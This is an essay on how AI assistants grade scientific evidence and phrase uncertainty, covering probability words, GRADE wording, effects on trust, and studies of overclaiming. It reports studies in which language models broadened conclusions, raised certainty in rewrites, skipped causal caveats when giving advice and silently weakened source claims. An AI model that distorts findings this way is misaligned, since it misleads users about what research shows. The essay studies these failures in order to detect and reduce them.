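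The choice of labels also changed how cautious the models seemed. When Fu and colleagues let GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence", average performance fell from 0.53 to 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Much of this fall occurred because the human graders had not used the extra labels, so every such answer counted as an error. When the researchers counted both labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose to 0.65, compared with 0.56 when it had only two options. The other two models did not improve. An evaluator who offers more labels than the human graders used can therefore mistake a difference in labels for excessive hedging.

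Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes another test, in which researchers asked ChatGPT ten times whether research had supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. The free ChatGPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and the free ChatGPT-5 mini 80% in 2025. Accuracy was only 16.4% on hypotheses that research had not supported. Answers to identical prompts also varied, and in several cases they split evenly between true and false.

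The university calls this about 60% better than chance, counting a random guess as right half the time. But journals mostly publish supported hypotheses. If the 16.4% applies to the 2025 test, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported for overall accuracy to reach 80%. A program that always answered "true" would then have scored at least 76%, so ChatGPT-5 mini showed very little ability to tell supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. These results come from older free models that answered from memory. The strong tendency to say "true" is still worth testing for in newer models, because an assistant with that tendency would tend to overclaim when a user suggested a plausible hypothesis.

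### Why a good forecast is not a grade

Recent models have had success at forecasting experiments, but this does not show that they can grade evidence, which means judging how far studies justify a claim. Suppose a company runs ten small trials of its own reading programme, and all of them report gains of about 0.3 standard deviations. A model could correctly forecast that the eleventh will report a similar gain. But if the staff who sold the programme also marked all the tests, the trials would still be poor evidence that it helps children read. The model could forecast the reported gain without working out how much of it might come from biased marking.

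Conversely, strong evidence about an average effect is not enough to predict a small trial's result precisely, because sampling error will move that result. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate sampling error, it accounted for almost two-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's squared error. That portion would have remained even if the model had predicted the true effects perfectly.

Comparing a forecast with a result can reveal weaknesses in a literature. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) discusses using earlier meta-analyses to forecast the results of large replications of infant research before anyone collects the new data. Researchers making such a forecast must estimate how much publication bias has inflated the earlier results and how much differences in study design will affect the new result. If the replication finds a smaller effect than the meta-analysis,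 they have a better idea of which problem was responsible.

An assistant should distinguish its forecasts of study results from its grades of the evidence. If it says "A new trial would probably find a gain of between 0 and 0.2", evaluators can check that forecast against the result. The assistant has to support a grade, such as "The evidence that the programme works is weak", by naming the flaws in the studies.

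### What search and reanalysis add

Vivalt tested models without search, but an assistant often has it. If someone has already replicated a study, reading the replication is better than forecasting its result. Search can also find a retraction or meta-analysis published after the model's training ended. In Lu's comparison, accuracy rose by 7 to 17 percentage points when models could read the relevant passage, which gives a rough idea of how much evidence can help. But Lu always supplied the right passage, while a search may return a press release or only the original paper. Search also makes forecasting harder to test, because a model can look up a published result.

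An assistant with access to the data can check a finding directly. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and one main claim from each of 180 SCORE studies. The model wrote and ran its own analysis five times per study. It produced a usable effect size for 169 of the studies and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those. Its average estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24% and within 0.20 in 50%. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reached the original conclusion about as often, and their estimates came within 0.05 in 34% and 31% of studies, respectively.

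Some mismatches are not mistakes by the model. Where the original data were unavailable, the researchers used data from a replication, and a correct analysis of new data can produce a different effect. They could compare Claude with human analysts on 82 studies, most with the original data.

| Agreement with the original study | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
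| Effect within 0.05 standard deviations | 40% | 28% |
| Effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 65% | 66% |

Claude's higher agreement does not necessarily make it the better analyst. The human analysts could choose any defensible method, while Claude was told to test the specific claim using the paper. Its effect sizes correlated moderately with the original ones (r = 0.46) but hardly at all with those from the human reanalyses (r = 0.11). An analyst who stays close to the paper is likely to repeat any questionable choices the original researchers made.

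The model agreed to within 0.05 standard deviations almost as often when it had only the abstract (22% of studies) as when it had the full text (24%). Asking it to confirm the claim or to be sceptical of it changed this rate by only four percentage points. That is reassuring for an assistant whose users often want a particular answer, although the abstract and the claim still revealed what the original researchers had found.

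Holtdirk and colleagues recommend this kind of reanalysis for screening rather than as a substitute for expert judgement. If an assistant reruns an analysis and gets a very different result, it has good reason to look more closely and should tell the user which choices produced the difference. If the result matches, the assistant can say that the published number follows from the data. It should not greatly raise its estimate of the chance that the finding will replicate, because SCORE found little relationship between reproducing a result and replicating it.

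## Choosing words and numbers for each level of certainty

After grading a claim, an assistant has to put the grade into a sentence. A word such as "probably" works only if readers understand it roughly as the assistant meant it, and research on probability words shows that readers often don't.

### What readers think "likely" means

Each person tends to interpret a probability word consistently, but interpretations vary between people. For example, van der Bles and colleagues note in their review that one reader might take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 100% on the IPCC's scale, 66 to 90% on the European Food Safety Authority's and 60 to 90% on NATO's. "Very unlikely" means less than 10% on the IPCC's scale but 5 to 20% in the American intelligence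 guidelines used in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019).

The best-known experiments use the IPCC's scale, which defines seven terms from "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) to "virtually certain" (over 99%). Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 people 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open the panel's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term.

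| Term | IPCC definition | Median reading without numbers in the sentence | Median reading with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence included no numbers, 53% of the estimates fell outside the panel's definitions, compared with 41% when it did. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, so an assistant that uses the phrase for a well-supported finding may make it sound less certain than it is. Access to the table of definitions helped only slightly, so defining an assistant's terms on a help page would probably do little good.

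The figures for "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem. Three of the six sentences with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" contained a double negative, such as a claim that heatwaves were very unlikely not to become more frequent. Some readers may have lost track of the negatives rather than misinterpreted the phrase.

The main pattern holds beyond one American campus. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and putting numbers beside the words again helped.

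Better definitions also help, but most readings still don't match them. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a set of cut-offs based on how Americans use the words. When the researchers tested these cut-offs on British and Australian answers, about 40% of readings matched the definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that research consistently criticises using probability words alone.

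Percentages apply to probabilities, not to certainty grades. An assistant can write "likely (66 to 90%)" about a forecast, but it would be making up a number if it wrote "70%" beside "moderate certainty," because certainty grading doesn't produce percentages.

### The standard GRADE sentences

*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) offers wording for certainty grades. Each suggested sentence combines words for the size of the effect with words for the certainty of the evidence.

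| Certainty | Marker | Example for a small but important effect |
|---|---|---|
| High | None | X reduces Y slightly |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | X probably reduces Y slightly |
| Low | "May" or "the evidence suggests" | X may reduce Y slightly |
| Very low | "The evidence is very uncertain" | X may reduce Y, but the evidence is very uncertain |

The wording for a large effect is "results in a large reduction", and for a trivial one it is "results in little to no difference". *There is life beyond the statistical significance* reports that Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has adopted these sentences.

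A model should base its description of an effect's size on the best estimate, and count the width of the confidence interval towards the certainty grade. Suppose a treatment raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, with an interval from −1.2 to 4.2, and one point is the smallest change that matters. If certainty is low, the model should write "the treatment may increase quality of life", even though the result is not statistically significant. This avoids the common mistake of reporting a non-significant result as "no effect".

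The rule works less well for estimates near zero. If the estimate were 0.3, with an interval from −1.8 to 2.3, the recommended sentence would be "the treatment may have little to no effect". Many readers would conclude that the treatment doesn't work, but the interval includes both important benefits and important harms. An assistant should therefore add that the studies cannot rule out an important effect in either direction.

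The right word for the size of an effect also depends on the starting risk. A 16% reduction in hip fractures means 3 fewer per 1,000 people if 20 would otherwise have had one, and 32 fewer if 200 would have. Santesso and colleagues therefore advise writers to judge size from absolute numbers. For claims that are not about interventions, they suggest describing associations, as in "age may be associated with hip fractures". Much of social science needs this wording, because "reduces" implies causation.

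The evidence for these sentences comes mostly from specialists. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, 72% of whom worked on the methods of reviews or guidelines. Nearly all who answered agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence. The plan was to revise any wording that more than 40% rejected, but the final list includes "suggests" for low-certainty evidence, which 57% found unacceptable. Some respondents also complained that "may" could equally mean "may not".

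Respondents also preferred "the evidence is uncertain" to "we are uncertain". The difference matters even more for an assistant, because a user who reads "I'm not sure whether this works" may conclude that the model doesn't know the research, when the research is inconclusive.

The survey measured whether people found the sentences acceptable, not whether they understood them. Trials that measure understanding have tended to test layouts rather than sentences. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results of non-commercial randomised clinical trials* covers five studies of formats for health professionals, such as summary tables and fishbone diagrams. How lay readers interpret "may reduce slightly" is still largely untested, and there is some reason to worry that they overlook the "may". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes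 a study in which words such as "may" and "possibly" made statements seem more complex but no less credible.

### What stated doubt does to trust and sharing

Many scientists and journalists fear that admitting doubt will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in four experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table shows how the two expressions of doubt changed readers' ratings, in standard deviations.

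| Rating | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

The range reduced readers' trust only slightly. The verbal statement reduced it more, but readers learned from it only that the figure might be wrong, not by how much, so they had good reason to trust the figure less. The experiments are therefore better evidence against expressing doubt vaguely than against expressing it in words.

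One experiment used figures on immigration, a subject on which British opinion is divided. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less than people who didn't, but both groups reacted to the uncertainty in much the same way. In another test, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9% made the rate seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust.

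Readers can miss a weak marker of uncertainty. In the third experiment, describing a figure as "estimated" did not make it seem less certain. In the second, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed, probably because readers didn't know what a normal range would be. An assistant that gives a range should therefore also explain whether it is wide enough to change the conclusion.

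These experiments concern the precision of official statistics. A user who learns that most trials were badly run may react differently, and van der Bles and colleagues call for research on that kind of doubt. The results are mixed even for numerical ranges. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths, rather than a single number, lowered people's general trust in scientists.

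Expressing uncertainty about a claim also slightly reduces how often people share it. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 2.2 million Twitter posts about research. A post that was one standard deviation more uncertain than another by the same user received about 4% fewer retweets, after adjustment for other features of the post. In an experiment, 292 people were less willing to share uncertain versions of ten posts (d = 0.22) and trusted them less (d = 0.39).

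ChatGPT wrote both versions for the experiment, and both were extreme. In one pair, a study either "unequivocally demonstrates" that a probiotic improves protein absorption or "suggests" that it "might potentially" do so. The experiment had no plainly worded version for comparison, so the results could reflect a reward for overclaiming as much as a penalty for doubt.

An assistant should not try to make users trust every claim as much as possible. If it reports that the evidence for a claim is weak, a reader who then trusts the claim less has understood the answer.

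### How users read a model's confidence

Users appear to treat a plain sentence as a confident one. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answers to hard trivia questions, showing them only how each answer began. Participants relied on plain answers about as often as on answers that opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", which they relied on nearly 90% of the time. When an answer opened with a phrase expressing doubt, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time. An assistant that states a low-certainty claim without expressing doubt is therefore likely to overclaim, even if it adds no confident words.

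*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports how 301 participants estimated the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one only 59 to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the correct answer 75 to 78% of the time. These probabilities contained useful information about the models' accuracy that the explanations did not convey.

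The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. Ratings rose clearly from "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised ratings, but they did not help participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Length alone could therefore make the evidence for a contested finding seem stronger.

Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence brought participants' ratings closer to the model's real accuracy. But this result came from a simulation that kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match, rather than from a new experiment. The matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Because those questions had known answers, the results also don't show how users interpret doubts about a body of research.

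### Whether models use the words consistently

Readers could learn to interpret a model's "probably" if the model always used it for the same level of confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether models use such words consistently, with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They instructed each model to use an epistemic marker, such as "probably", when it was uncertain, then asked it the same question many more times. They measured a model's confidence in a sentence as the share of the new answers that did not contradict it.

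A marker's value for a given model is the average confidence of the sentences that contain it. If a model used "probably" in two sentences, and 9 of 10 new answers were consistent with the first and 7 of 10 with the second, the value of "probably" would be 0.8. Liu and Cohan checked whether these values carried over to other questions.

The values for markers such as "probably" carried over fairly well within one set of questions, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16. Between sets, the errors were 0.12 to 0.29, so "probably" may mean something different in a history answer than in a medical one. Different markers also had similar values, so a model's choice between "probably" and "possibly" revealed little about its confidence.

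The models appeared to rank the markers consistently. For 11 of the 13, the average correlation between rankings on different sets was at least 0.68. But much of this consistency came from the contrast between sentences with and without a marker. When Liu and Cohan left out the unmarked sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B.

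This measure of confidence has a weakness, because a model that repeats the same mistake every time counts as confident. Newer models may also do better than those in the study, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, the results are a good reason not to let a model choose its markers without a set rule. It should grade the evidence first and then use the fixed wording for that grade.

### Choosing a format

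Numbers suit anything researchers have measured, such as an effect size, an interval or the number of participants. They also suit forecasts, as in "a new trial would probably find a benefit (60 to 75%)". Budescu and colleagues recommend narrowing such a range when the evidence allows, and participants in their experiment responded to narrower ranges. Words are better for the certainty grade. An answer will often need both, with a number for the size of the effect and a word for how well the evidence supports it.

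A single verdict is quick to read and easy to remember, but it hides differences in certainty between claims. Cochrane's summary tables report certainty separately for each outcome (Hilgart, Miles and Chase, 2024, *How to present an informative summary of findings table for systematic reviews*). But a parent who asks one question about social media doesn't need six grades, so an assistant can grade only the claims the user asked about and any others the user would probably infer. For example, someone who reads that cutting down helps young adults will tend to assume that it also helps teenagers, so the claim about teenagers needs its own grade.

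A statement of doubt is more useful when it includes the reason. A parent who reads that "the evidence is weak because the experiments lasted only a few weeks" learns what is missing as well as that the evidence is weak. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to name the source of uncertainty and, where appropriate, to state the extent to which more research could reduce it.

The reason a model gives for its uncertainty has to come from its grading of the evidence. If it picks the hedge first, it may invent a reason to justify it. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity. When told to explain the answer while sounding unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

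Short answers are usually better for casual questions, and they avoid the extra confidence that length creates. But caveats may be the first thing to go, especially since Belem and colleagues found that models tend to make a text sound more certain when they rewrite it. Assistants should follow Cochrane's rule for summaries. *Reporting the review*, by Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, tells authors to keep the results, conclusions and caveats consistent between the full text and any shorter version. To save space, an assistant should cut study names and background before it cuts a marker of certainty or the main reason for doubt. A full answer makes sense when the user has a decision to make or asks for the evidence.

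### Recommended sentences

The table adapts the GRADE wording for general readers. It uses "probably" for moderate certainty and reserves "likely" for probabilities. Readers might overlook "may", so the low-certainty sentences also state that the evidence is weak.

| Certainty | Large effect | Small but important effect | Little or no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | X greatly reduces Y | X slightly reduces Y | X makes little or no difference to Y |
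| Moderate | X probably greatly reduces Y | X probably slightly reduces Y | X probably makes little or no difference to Y |
| Low | X may greatly reduce Y, but the evidence is weak because… | X may slightly reduce Y, but the evidence is weak because… | X may make little or no difference to Y, but the evidence is weak because… |
| Very low | The evidence is too weak to tell whether X affects Y, because… | Same wording | Same wording |

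For a descriptive claim, "is linked to lower Y" replaces "reduces Y". If a grade falls on the border between two levels, Santesso and colleagues allow the wording for either one. No experiment has compared these adapted sentences with the originals, so developers should test them on users before relying on them.

Applied to the earlier question about social media and depression, the table gives an answer of about 50 words:

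"Cutting down on social media for a few weeks probably slightly reduces depressive symptoms in young adults. In experiments, someone who cut down had fewer symptoms than someone who didn't about 56% of the time. Cutting down may also slightly help teenagers, but the evidence is weak because few experiments have included them."

For growth-mindset programmes, the high-certainty claim needs no uncertainty marker: "These programmes do not raise students' grades by much on average." The claim of a small average gain is low-certainty, so it needs both a marker and a reason: "They may raise grades very slightly, but the evidence is weak because many trials had flaws and studies that found no benefit may be missing."

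## Overclaiming: how it happens and how to detect it

An assistant can grade the evidence correctly and still overclaim when it writes the answer, because changing a word or two can broaden a claim, make it more certain, or make it causal. The table shows five common forms.

| Form | Source | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a hedge | The happiness response to having a child may be strongest the first time | The happiness of parenthood is strongest the first time |
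| Turning a past result into a general truth | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats |
| Widening the population | Disinformation had strong harmful effects on participants' climate change beliefs | Disinformation significantly undermines individuals' beliefs in climate change |
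| Turning correlation into cause | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |
| Turning a finding into advice | The findings have immediate implications for government communicators | Government communicators should consider more formal designs |

The wine example combines two phrases from the coding scheme in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The other four examples are lightly shortened model outputs from Peters and Chin-Yee and from Belem and colleagues.

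A sentence can overclaim in several ways, even when it is hedged. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a trial compared two drugs for preventing blood clots in people having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis. The model wrote that the study "suggests" one drug works better after hip or knee replacement. The verb is cautious, but omitting osteoarthritis extends the claim to people who had the surgery for other reasons. A search for words like "suggests" would not catch this.

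### Broader conclusions in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries written by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised abstracts and 600 summarised full medical articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from leading medical journals and half from science journals such as *Nature* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. Two experts coded a text as "generalised" if it stated any result as a generic or in the present tense, or if it recommended an action. Generics matter because lay readers take them to apply more widely than scientists in the field do, as Peters and colleagues found. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and agreement was good (0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

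The table shows the share of texts with a generalised conclusion, for the 100 medical abstracts.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | Not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
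| Claude 2 | 19% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |

Peters and Chin-Yee report significantly more overclaiming than in the original abstracts for six of the ten models. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, does not meet their stricter threshold for multiple tests (p = 0.047, where the threshold was 0.025). The older models most often overclaimed by turning a quantified claim into a generic one. They seldom added advice. When given a plain request, GPT-4 Turbo added advice to 2.5% of its summaries and removed it from 3.5%.

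Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26), though Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, much as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the instruction did not mention scope, and a model can get every fact right while stating the conclusion too broadly.

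These rates come from medicine, where leading journals often prefer results in the past tense. The study's counts imply that 88 of the 100 abstracts from science journals already contained a generalised conclusion, as did 83 to 91 of each older model's summaries of them. Once an abstract counted as generalised, the coding could not record any further broadening. The study is therefore much weaker evidence about summaries of social science than about summaries of clinical trials.

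For the full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other experts. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). A ratio of odds this large overstates how much more often the models generalised. If 20% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, for example, the models' share would be about 55%, less than three times as high. Human writers with a less expert audience might also have generalised more.

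All ten models have since been replaced. Peters and Chin-Yee found more broadening in the newer models overall, but they tested those in March 2025, so we can't infer from that trend how today's models behave.

### Changes in certainty

A rewrite can change how certain a claim sounds without changing its scope. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models significantly changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. Belem and colleagues measured what they call certainty distortion, the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than the source when the task was to preserve its meaning.

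To measure it, they showed GPT-5.4-mini the source and the rewrite, labeled only "Text A" and "Text B", and asked which stated its main finding more confidently. They then swapped the order and asked again. If the model picked the source once and the rewrite once, they counted the pair as a tie.

In a test of this method, 129 people compared 240 pairs of texts. They often disagreed with one another (agreement was only about 0.25). GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing models over hundreds of sentences, but its result for any one sentence is uncertain.

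The main tests used five models, most of them small: GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

| Task | Rewrites with changed certainty (lowest and highest model) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing a scientific finding | 38% and 64% |
| Rewriting a scientific finding as news | 44% and 75% |
| Paraphrasing a sentence from a chest X-ray report | 24% and 38% |
| Simplifying a sentence from a chest X-ray report | 13% and 27% |

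The models tended to raise certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, though GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 were about balanced on scientific findings. Four of the five models raised the certainty of 50 to 75% of the most hedged findings but lowered the certainty of only 20 to 50% of the firmest ones. Raising certainty is a particular problem for contested findings, where the hedges contain much of the information.

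Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on news rewriting, the task with the most distortion.

| Model | Changed | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 44% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 75% | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 20% |

Larger models did better in the Claude family, but size made little difference to the overall error rate in the other two families. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it, so not all stronger models tend to overclaim. These models have successors, so developers should measure whether their own model overstates or understates certainty before trying to correct it.

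Most of the changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear differences, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4 and 16% across the original five models, four of which still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Shortening the text explains some of the rise in certainty, since hedges take up words. But even when the length changed by no more than one word, several models raised certainty in about half of their news rewrites.

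In a further test, closer to what an assistant does with a paper, the five models paraphrased and summarised 500 abstracts, a fifth of them from psychology. Certainty changed in 15 to 25% of the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version, and it rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. This result is less secure because the researchers did not validate the method against human judges for whole documents.

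Errors can also build up when a model rewrites its own text. For scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but for X-ray reports, the share of Claude Haiku's outputs that were more certain than the original grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. One report said there "could be" fluid around the lungs. Successive paraphrases changed this to "may be present" and then stated that the fluid was present. An assistant that summarises a paper and later shortens the summary should check the final version against the paper, not against its earlier summary.

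Prompting helped only partly. Instructions to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original degree of certainty reduced distortion from 51 to 40% in paraphrases and from 64 to 42% in news rewrites. With the instruction about certainty, overstatement and understatement roughly balanced, but about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source, so someone who reads only one answer may get a distorted one.

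More specific instructions may do better. The prompt for lay summaries in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) tells the model to write "may be associated with" rather than "causes" where the source is tentative, and to keep sample sizes and confidence intervals. Developers would need to test such wording on their own model. The evidence conflicts on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, Peters and Chin-Yee found far less broadening, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion.

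Distortion can also depend on what the source claims. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that when a source's claim conflicts with what a model has learned, the model sometimes weakens or reverses the claim without telling the reader.

### From correlation to advice

The models in Peters and Chin-Yee's study seldom added advice to a summary, but users often ask for advice directly. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six descriptions of a correlation, such as lower labour costs at companies that had adopted AI. None justified a causal conclusion. The prompt asked for an academic examination of the causal relationship in one condition, and in the other it asked what a company should do or how to present the case to management. A response passed if it named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation.

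| Model | Asked to examine causation | Asked for advice | Asked for advice, then to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura followed the advice with one sentence: "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships."

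Okumura interprets the drop as an effect of the practical setting. But the academic prompt also told the models to think about causation, so the experiment cannot separate the setting from the instruction. It does show that the models could usually spot the problem but seldom raised it unprompted. How the user framed the request mattered too. Of the 35 practical responses that passed, 34 came from the only scenario in which the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five, the user took some action for granted, and only one of the 200 responses passed. All six scenarios concerned AI in business, so the rates may differ for questions about health or education.

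### Press releases and news

People overclaim in the same ways. Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by leading British universities in 2011, with the original articles and 668 news stories. A replication, *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), found similar exaggeration.

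| Press release went beyond the article by | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Giving more direct advice | 40% | 51% |
| Making a stronger causal claim from a correlation | 33% | 27% |
| Applying animal or cell results to people | 36% | 21% |

When a press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. This is a correlation, and press officers and journalists may be prone to exaggerate the same findings. An assistant that retrieves a press release or a news story should nevertheless look for the paper before repeating a causal claim. Writers may also be able to improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that these overstatements became less common after the 2014 study. Its authors believe that most exaggeration comes from trying to be clear and striking rather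 than from an intention to mislead.

Coverage of Peters and Chin-Yee's own study shows how easily overclaiming happens. Live Science's headline, *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, makes a general claim in the present tense, based on particular models that were soon out of date. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That was the rate for one model with one prompt, and the researchers counted broader conclusions without checking whether they were inaccurate.

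The studies measured different things, so we can't use the press release figures to judge whether people or models overclaim more. Belem and colleagues also applied their measure to human-written news about the same scientific findings. They found that certainty had changed in 24% of that news, compared with 44 to 75% of the five models' news rewrites. But the journalists had more context and different instructions, so this is only a rough comparison.

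### When broadening is justified

Some broadening is part of good summarising, because readers usually want to know what a study means for people now, not only what happened to its participants. Peters and Chin-Yee give one example of an overgeneralisation in which a summary changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" when describing bariatric surgery and a lower incidence of some cancers, but few readers would be misled by that change.

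Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries with the original texts, on the grounds that any departure from the text is an error when the user asked only for a summary. They accept broad claims that the evidence supports, but they did not judge whether it supported the models' broader claims. Their rates therefore measure how often models went beyond the source, not how often they made unsupported claims. Some changes are plainly serious. For example, a trial found that a diabetes drug controlled young people's blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, and one model called the drug an "effective and safe" treatment option.

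Their answer is convincing for summaries but incomplete for an assistant that answers questions, because the source may overclaim. *Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) found a causal claim in 31% of 81,132 conclusions. Some of those claims may have been justified, but *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* describes a review of 50 widely shared health studies in which 34% overstated the evidence for a causal effect. A faithful summary of such a study would repeat the overstatement. An assistant therefore has to check its wording against both the source and its own grade of the evidence. If twenty good studies support a general claim, the assistant can state that claim even though each paper reports only its own sample.

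### Checking one answer

A user can run this check with the answer and its main source, and a developer can automate much of it.

1. Write out each claim in the answer, including any that a reader would infer, and put the matching sentence from the paper beside it.
2. Compare the hedges, the tense, the population and the size of the effect. Note every difference, in either direction.
3. Compare the causal wording on Sumner and colleagues' scale, which rises from "associated with" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". If the study design cannot support the paper's own wording, use a weaker verb than the paper does. Because general readers often struggle to distinguish "might increase" from "associated with", also say outright that the study cannot show cause.
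4. Look for advice, including implied advice. If the user asked for a recommendation, send Okumura's follow-up sentence and see whether the answer changes.
5. For each claim that goes beyond the paper, look for other evidence that supports it. Keep the broader claim if the certainty grade covers it, and narrow it if not.
6. To automate the comparison, give another model both sentences without labels, ask which is more confident, and repeat with the order reversed. Treat a consistent difference as a reason to reread the answer, since even people often disagree about a single pair.

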